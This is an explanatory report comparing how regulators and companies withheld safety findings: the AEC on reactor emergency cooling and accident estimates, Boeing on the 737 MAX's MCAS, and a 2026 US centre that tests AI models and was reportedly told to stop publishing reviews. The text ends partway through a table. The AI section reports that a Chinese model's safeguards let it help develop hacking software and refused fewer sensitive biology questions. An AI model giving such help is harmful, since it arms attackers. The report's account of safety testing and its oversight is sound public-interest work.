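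Until the mid-1960s the AEC's experts expected the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1966 they recognised that a large molten core might break through it, so safety depended on the emergency cooling. An AEC task force, with half its members from industry, concluded that existing systems were good enough. The AEC published the task force's report in October 1967 but withdrew its series number, which made it harder to find. The AEC's press release revealed nothing about the report's contents.

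Nobody had tested emergency cooling in a reactor that had lost its water. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor had begun a $19.4 million programme in 1963 to build a special reactor, drain its coolant and see what happened. The AEC later turned this project, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), into a test of the emergency cooling, and the redesign almost halted construction for two years. Poor management and stricter quality standards delayed it further. In 1967 the contractor had planned to start tests with a nuclear core in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected the main ones in late 1974.

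Safety research was also short of money. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, was shifting safety funds to the breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it burned. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing the reactors.

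### The Idaho and Oak Ridge tests

While they waited for LOFT, researchers in Idaho used a crude model with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. In four tests in November and December 1970, they heated the core, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

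In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant". That same month the AEC adopted a rule requiring reactors to have a system to provide "abundant emergency core cooling", according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

The tests did not prove that a real system would fail. The model had a single cooling loop, so the emergency water could easily escape through the break. Commercial reactors had two to four loops, and water entering through an unbroken one might reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, which raised doubts about the calculations that designers used for real reactors. One of the scientists said they were fairly sure they could flood a core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

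Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found problems with the cladding. Industry tests had indicated that the tubes would swell by no more than 60%, but Oak Ridge found that the swelling might exceed 100%. The manufacturers said that cladding would survive up to about 1,480 °C, but at Oak Ridge it became brittle after two minutes at 1,370 °C and after 35 minutes at 1,070 °C.

### How the results became public

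Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave the problem to a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, and wanted no public discussion until it reported. Hanauer learned that researchers had dismantled the test model to build a better one, and that the AEC had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. An official from Shaw's division, which was also part of the AEC, told Hanauer about the cladding only after he asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

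The AEC did not tell Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy either, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then hurriedly wrote to the committee that safety margins might be smaller than predicted, and the committee released his letter. The Post published its story on 26 May 1971. Even reactor companies complained that the AEC had left them with nothing to tell their customers.

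In June, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Walker thinks its motives were mainly political. The Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing, the AEC's licensing boards needed reassurance, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

Still, the criteria would force some plants to run at lower power, with cuts of perhaps 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida. They limited the cladding temperature to about 1,260 °C in an accident and required designers to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. The AEC imposed this costly precaution four months after the Idaho report. By contrast, the limit on withdrawn rods that NIKIET proposed had still not taken effect more than two years later, when Chernobyl exploded.

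### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) was founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race. In July 1971 it published a report concluding that emergency cooling was "likely to fail". The report contained no new data, but it described the problem in terms journalists could use, and network television covered it.

Some of the AEC's own scientists privately shared these doubts. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not think the new temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Cottrell did not oppose nuclear power, and six years earlier he had complained that an alarming study of reactor accidents would damage the industry.

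In December 1971 the licensing board for the Indian Point II reactor in New York said it knew too little about emergency cooling to grant an operating licence. Opponents could now raise the same objection at every other plant. The AEC had already announced plans to address the question in a single national hearing, which opened on 27 January 1972 and ended on 25 July 1973, after sessions totalling about six months.

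The AEC chose its own employees as the hearing board. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the other parties as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the UCS as its technical arm. The hearing produced 20,000 pages of testimony and about as many pages of documents. Ford and Kendall were writing for the UCS and were hardly neutral, but they make the checkable claim that no earlier public hearing had let outsiders examine the AEC's safety policy and how the agency arrived at it.

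Cross-examination was valuable because many of the people with doubts worked for the AEC or its contractors. They probably would not have criticised their employer in a newspaper, but they had to answer questions at a hearing. Researchers travelled from Idaho to Washington for the hearing. According to Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the safety margins assumed for commercial plants had to be revised downward.

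Dissenters still faced consequences for speaking up. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. In May 1972 *Science* ran an article on the dissenters titled "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter is Hard", which Idaho National Laboratory cites in its history. Leaks had helped to start the controversy, but much of the paper record came out later, through hundreds of Freedom of Information Act requests by UCS researchers.

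In December 1973 the AEC issued its final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit slightly:

| Cladding temperature | Significance |
|---|---|
| 1,480 °C | Highest safe temperature, according to manufacturers |
| 1,370 °C | Brittle after two minutes at Oak Ridge |
| 1,260 °C | AEC's interim limit (1971) |
| 1,200 °C | AEC's final limit (1973) |
| 1,070 °C | Brittle after 35 minutes at Oak Ridge |

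Even the final limit was above the lowest temperature at which Oak Ridge had seen the cladding become brittle. A temperature limit alone cannot prevent embrittlement, because the damage also depends on how long the cladding stays hot. The final criteria therefore also limited oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness, which partly met the objection that Cottrell's staff had raised privately two years earlier.

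### Was the AEC right about the safety margins?

The AEC argued that the Idaho model did not resemble a real reactor, that other cooling tests had gone as predicted, and that a large pipe was very unlikely to break. It also said that its rules included several worst-case assumptions, such as every fuel rod becoming equally hot. Walker thinks the public debate neglected these arguments, and adds that the open questions eventually turned out to be resolvable.

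LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. Emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed several hundred degrees below the 1973 limit. This is good evidence that the margins were large. However, LOFT produced only 50 MW of heat, about a thirtieth of Oyster Creek's output, and some of the AEC's safety advisers had doubted that its results would apply to big reactors.

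But the AEC did not have this evidence in 1971. If the Idaho model was too crude to show that emergency cooling would fail, it could not show that the cooling would work either, yet the AEC was licensing reactors on the assumption that it would. Although the AEC's engineers were probably right about the cooling, its officials were wrong to withhold the results. Walker thinks withholding them turned a "worrisome technical question" into a public relations disaster.

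### The accident study that the AEC withheld

The AEC also kept an update of an earlier accident study from the public for eight years. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated in the original report, WASH-740, that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress had wanted the estimate while considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government insured nuclear plants against accidents too large for private insurers. The act was due to expire in 1967, so in 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update.

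Some AEC staff hoped that better safety equipment would reduce the estimated damage. But Brookhaven's scientists were studying the worst case, so they had to assume that the equipment failed, and the newer reactors were much larger and contained more radioactive material. They found that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, but they soon decided to leave casualties out of the report.

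The AEC then looked for a reassuring probability to set beside these figures. A contractor examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the chance were exactly one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be:

(499/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

A record that short could show only that the odds of an accident were not much worse than one in 500. Another method put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion, which Wellock says the regulatory staff considered useless.

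The AEC needed to show that a reactor accident could be frightening to justify renewing the insurance, but it did not want opponents of nuclear power to have the details of the findings. One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish them. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on the public but too large for the companies to bear.

The AEC showed the drafts to an industry committee, which asked it to withhold them. In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that an accident was very unlikely but could cause "substantially more" damage than the 1957 study had estimated. The letter was accurate, but the AEC gave no figures and concealed the extent of the work. The Soviet delegation in Vienna did something similar when it put a hint about the rods in its section on remedies. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors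 of a trade journal not to mention the new study.

Palfrey gave in. David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked him for the report, and Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen did not believe him, and in October 1965 he accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. So a free press revealed that the study existed but did not force the AEC to release it. The AEC later refused a request for it from Senator Mike Gravel and promised him a new study instead.

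In 1973 Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued the AEC over twenty plants licensed under the interim cooling criteria (*Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). Myron Cherry represented them in the case, *Nader v. Ray* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1973). He also threatened to sue for the WASH-740 update, and the AEC's leaders decided they had no choice and released it. By 1980 the writer Grossman (1980) could ask the NRC for a single numbered letter from the file and enclose a dime for the copying.

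The AEC expected the new study to supersede the old one. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor who led the study, told the commissioners in May 1973 that the chance of a serious core-melt accident was about one in a million, before he had done most of the analysis. When his team published its draft in August 1974, the estimate was one in 17,000, and most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once. Large pipe breaks, the main subject of the cooling dispute, contributed less to the risk than almost everyone had thought, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*.

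### Which Soviet conditions the AEC shared

| Condition | Soviet nuclear industry | AEC |
|---|---|---|
| Same body promoted and regulated reactors | Yes, while the regulator was inside the weapons ministry | Yes |
| Roots in a secret weapons programme | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to keep electricity flowing | Yes | Yes, with shortages feared in 1971 |
| Officials withheld bad results | Yes, after the Leningrad accident | Yes, on cooling and WASH-740 |
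| Reviewers refused to approve a reactor over a safety doubt | No known case for the RBMK | Yes, at Indian Point II |
| Outsiders could question the experts | No | Yes, from 1972 |
| Citizens could go to court for documents | No | Yes |
| Press could report safety failures | Only within limits that excluded accidents | Yes |

The AEC initially resembled the Soviet pattern more than its later troubles suggest. The 1946 law that founded it created "a virtual government monopoly" of atomic technology, according to the NRC's short history. By the 1960s private companies were building and running the power reactors, but they did little to make the agency more open. Manufacturers wanted the WASH-740 update kept secret and thought much of the AEC's safety research unnecessary.

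Congress was a weaker check on the AEC than its formal powers suggest. The Joint Committee had power over the AEC and the right to its information, but it wanted reactors built quickly. In 1965 its chairman, Chet Holifield, approved the uninformative letter before the AEC sent it. The committee became a more effective check in 1971, when members visited the laboratory and heard about the tests without going through the AEC's leadership.

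### The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act dissolved the AEC. Regulation went to the new NRC, while reactor development and nuclear weapons went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The officials who licensed reactors therefore no longer answered to the people responsible for promoting them. The Commerce Department lacks this separation today, since it both promotes American industry and tests AI models.

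Bartel attributes the change to the AEC's conflicting duties. The cooling hearings had made the conflict hard to ignore, and even members of the Joint Committee began to talk about breaking up the agency. But the White House and others in Congress already wanted to merge it into a larger energy department, so the hearings were probably only part of the reason for the change.

The new regulator, the NRC, was more willing to correct itself in public. In 1975 it published the final version of Rasmussen's study with a summary that presented the risk of nuclear accidents as low compared with other dangers. After Congressman Morris Udall objected that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed outside reviewers, who praised the methods but found the summary overstated. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

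Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, which operators made worse because they misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to both small leaks and human error in a published report more than four years earlier. According to Wellock, the NRC applied the study's lessons to its regulations only after the accident.

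## Boeing's 737 MAX: a flaw withheld by a private company

Airlines began flying the 737 MAX, built by the private company Boeing, in 2017. Its pilots did not know it had software that could push the nose down without their command. That software was central to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. No ministry designed the aircraft or ordered anyone to buy it, so the case tests whether operators can remain ignorant of a dangerous feature when the state does not direct the industry.

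The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff judge Boeing severely, but they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch. It put larger engines on its existing 737, which sits so low that engineers had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle is too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, although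 FAA rules required a smooth response.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in a loop:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
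3. If the reading was still high after the pilots had corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again.

The loop ends by itself when the sensor works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle. A broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, and MCAS did not check it against the other sensor. Pilots could stop the loop with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but they first had to recognise what was happening.

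Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The RBMK's designers had likewise begun with full-length control rods and later shortened them.

### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing at first designed MCAS only for high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

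In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The test came more than three years before MCAS was redesigned, so it presumably involved the weaker version. Boeing's engineers cited the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that the FAA, airlines or pilots ever received it. Boeing said that no rule required it to share those documents.

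Some Boeing employees raised safety questions about MCAS during its development. In December 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told it was not, although a pilot might fight the software and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly.

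Boeing's employees collectively had all the relevant information, but the man who approved the design did not have all of it. This resembles the Soviet design institutes' failure to work out what their own measurements implied.

### Why the manuals left it out

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA decided otherwise. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the possible cost to Boeing from this one customer was:

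200 × $1 million = $200 million, or 391 × $1 million = $391 million with the options

In May 2013 Teal listed MCAS among the risks to the training goal. A few weeks later, a group of employees recorded a concern that presenting it as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. The House committee concedes that this was technically accurate. But the entry in Boeing's tracking database listed cost as the problem to solve and did not mention making the system easier to understand.

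On 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it either. That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours.

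The RBMK's procedures gave operators a minimum ORM, though not the most important reason for it, whereas Boeing told MAX pilots nothing about MCAS. Boeing arguably told its operators less than NIKIET did, since NIKIET had sent its rod measurements to the station directors.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, said manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems. This is reasonable, because important pages are easy to miss in a long manual, but it is less convincing as a defense because the 2013 record does not give it as the reason.

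The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for a related fault, which Boeing could hardly have misunderstood. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, did not consider the alert critical to safety, and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as working.

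### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked their employer's designs on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept final approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed both to Boeing in the last months before certification.

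One representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee acknowledged that representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent.

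The FAA was partly informed. Boeing says that it told the agency MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version in test flights. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to disconnected groups, which made its significance hard to see. The officials who decided on training and manuals were in a different group from those who watched the flights.

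By one account, the Soviet regulator had belonged to the weapons ministry. In the American case, people whose careers depended on Boeing did part of the regulator's work. The regulator, a government agency, had chosen to rely on them, so the MAX is not purely a case of private secrecy.

### The two crashes and the months between them

The day before the first crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, but an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

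On 29 October 2018 a new crew flew that aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November about unwanted nose-down movements, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had included it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

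By December, the FAA had estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. At the end of January 2019, Boeing was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the manual, and it asked for the lightest category of training. On 10 March, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

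Ignorance of MCAS explains the first crash better than the second. By the time of the second crash, in March 2019, the airlines had heard of MCAS and the FAA had estimated the risk of further crashes. The agency wrongly thought there was time for a software fix.

### Pilots and maintenance

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their October 2019 report. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that these included the crew's manual flying and communication, in which instructors had already seen weaknesses during training. One investigator said the crash would not have happened without all nine. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators also criticised the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds.

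Maintenance was poor too. A Florida repair shop had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as proof of his work on the sensor, but they showed a different aircraft.

Albright (2019), who writes for other pilots, worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The crew of the flight to Jakarta survived the fault, which supports his view, but they had a third pilot to help. The captains of both lost aircraft had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing's test pilot had struggled in the simulator.

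If all nine factors were necessary, better training or a comparison of the two sensors might have prevented the Lion Air crash. Boeing could have added the sensor comparison to every MAX with one software change. It did so after the crashes, and told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) and other newspapers that the new software would prevent the same conditions "from ever happening again".

### The criminal case

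In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution. Boeing would pay more than $2.5 billion and admitted misleading regulators but did not plead guilty, according to Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021). In a statement quoted by Inside Defense, the company stressed that the case rested on the conduct of two former employees. The House committee's account is much broader and includes senior managers. Prosecutors later charged Forkner individually, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

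The case against the company then went on for five more years:

- **May 2024:** The department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud.
- **July 2024:** Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.
- **May 2025:** The department agreed not to prosecute, in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms. It argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment.
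- **November 2025:** O'Connor dismissed the charge. He called the families' objections compelling but said the law did not let him block the deal merely because he disagreed with it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- **March 2026:** An appeals court refused to revive the case. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the judges held that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered and that they had no power to review the merits of the dismissal.
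- **May 2026:** The same court declined to rehear the case, as Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported.

The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 but now called it too late. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families supported the 2025 deal, according to *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* (San Mateo Daily Journal).

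No criminal jury will therefore decide what the company as a whole knew, but civil juries have continued to hear claims for damages. On 12 August 2026, one awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026).

### How the flaw came out, compared with the RBMK

| | RBMK | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
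| First notice to other operators | New rod limits in under six weeks | Message naming MCAS in 12 days |
| Official accident report explaining the fault | About five years | One year |
| Outsiders able to stop its use | None | Foreign aviation authorities |
| Criminal trials | Plant staff, convicted | One Boeing employee, acquitted |

Foreign regulators made the biggest difference. The MAX flew all over the world, so China, the European Union and Canada could ground it without American consent. They did so before the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. RBMKs operated only in the Soviet Union, and the IAEA's advisers depended on what Soviet experts chose to tell them. Indonesia, by contrast, investigated an American aircraft itself and published the result.

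Congress could also demand Boeing's records, and released some of them at a hearing a year after the first crash. But these checks worked only after people had died. Boeing was harder to examine than the AEC had been in one respect, because the Freedom of Information Act, which had opened the AEC's files to its critics, covers federal agencies and not private companies. Before the first crash, a journalist who suspected a problem with MCAS could not have used the act to get Boeing's 2013 meeting record.

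Competition had mixed effects. Unlike a Soviet ministry, Boeing had a reason to protect its reputation for safety, because airlines could buy from Airbus instead. But airlines also wanted to avoid paying for simulator training, and Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals partly to help them do so.

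## US government testing of AI models and the halt to public reports

America's leading AI developers are private companies that publish their own safety reports, but a small government centre also tests some of their models before release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews. By August the White House had also prepared rules for reviewing new models and shown the rules only to the companies involved.

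### What the centre tests

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by complaining of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

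CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also looks for backdoors in foreign models. But it must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards. The AEC had a similar double role, but unlike CAISSI, which can't block anything, it could refuse a licence.

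The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre published its assessment on 17 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The centre plots overall ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time.

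The centre also tested the safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 would help develop software for breaking into computers, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. All these findings could help a company decide whether to build on GLM-5.2.

CAISI has access to unreleased American models only because their developers allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, by which time the centre had also renegotiated the older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents its agreement as a way to improve testing methods and build public trust. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety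 agency resigns after three months* reports that the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the three new agreements later in May and never explained why. The agreements seem to remain in effect.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

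### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He opened it by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He asked for a voluntary arrangement in which companies could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

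The order also requires the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a second, classified kind of testing, which measures how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ted Budd, a Republican senator, summarised these provisions in a letter and noted that the NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

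A company might therefore not learn about a flaw that government testers had found in its model. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the designers knew about the flaw in the control rods and the operators did not. The NSA would often have good reason to tell a company about a weakness it wanted fixed. But intelligence agencies also collect weaknesses for their own use, so an outsider can't assume that the NSA would always tell the company.

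### The reported halt

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's unnamed sources identified the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible, and expected the centre to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

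According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected organisations that would search for security holes. The government has not officially given these concerns as a reason for withholding the reports. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

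Some of the Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, saying the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal considered it a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. If so, the halt may have had as much to do with who would control the testing as with what attackers might learn from it.

In a letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". The AP wrote in November that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had evidently asked earlier. By November the AP was also stating as fact that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

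That is too broad. NIST lists several publications from after the reported halt:

- The assessment of GLM-5.2, and later one of its successor, GLM-5.3.
- A joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI, it covered the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that they trailed those of the leading American models.
- Advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.
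- Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

In October the company Scale also published DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models developed in partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a tool to help government agencies judge risk. The centre and its partners have continued to publish methods, advice and findings on Chinese models, but the list includes no new assessment of an American company's model.

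The gap may be older than June. The earlier assessments on the list from the centre's CAISI period are also of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The last published tests of models before release date from the time of the AI Safety Institute, which worked on one with its British counterpart. The June instruction may therefore have stopped a kind of public report that the centre was hardly producing for American models.

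The GLM-5.2 assessment also weakens the argument that such reports are too dangerous to publish. In it, the centre publicly reported that a model anyone could download would help to develop cyberattacks. Z.ai had already released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so attackers could find this out for themselves, while potential customers needed the warning. The centre could reasonably treat an unreleased American model differently because its developer can still fix a fault. But that reason no longer justifies withholding a report once the American model goes on sale, since its customers need warnings too.

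The evidence on CAISI shows only that officials restricted one way for the centre to tell the public about any flaw it might find. It does not prove that the centre has found a serious flaw in an American model and hidden it. The RBMK record, by contrast, includes letters describing a particular defect.

### Who is in charge of CAISSI

The centre's leadership has been unstable in 2026. In April it lost its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department said Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary" and that it expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, who had become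 head of NIST only at the end of June, was also running the centre.

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly stopped its reports.

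A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Four weeks later, two former government officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. The two asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for current staff.

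| Claim about CAISSI | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It has no permanent director | The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation |
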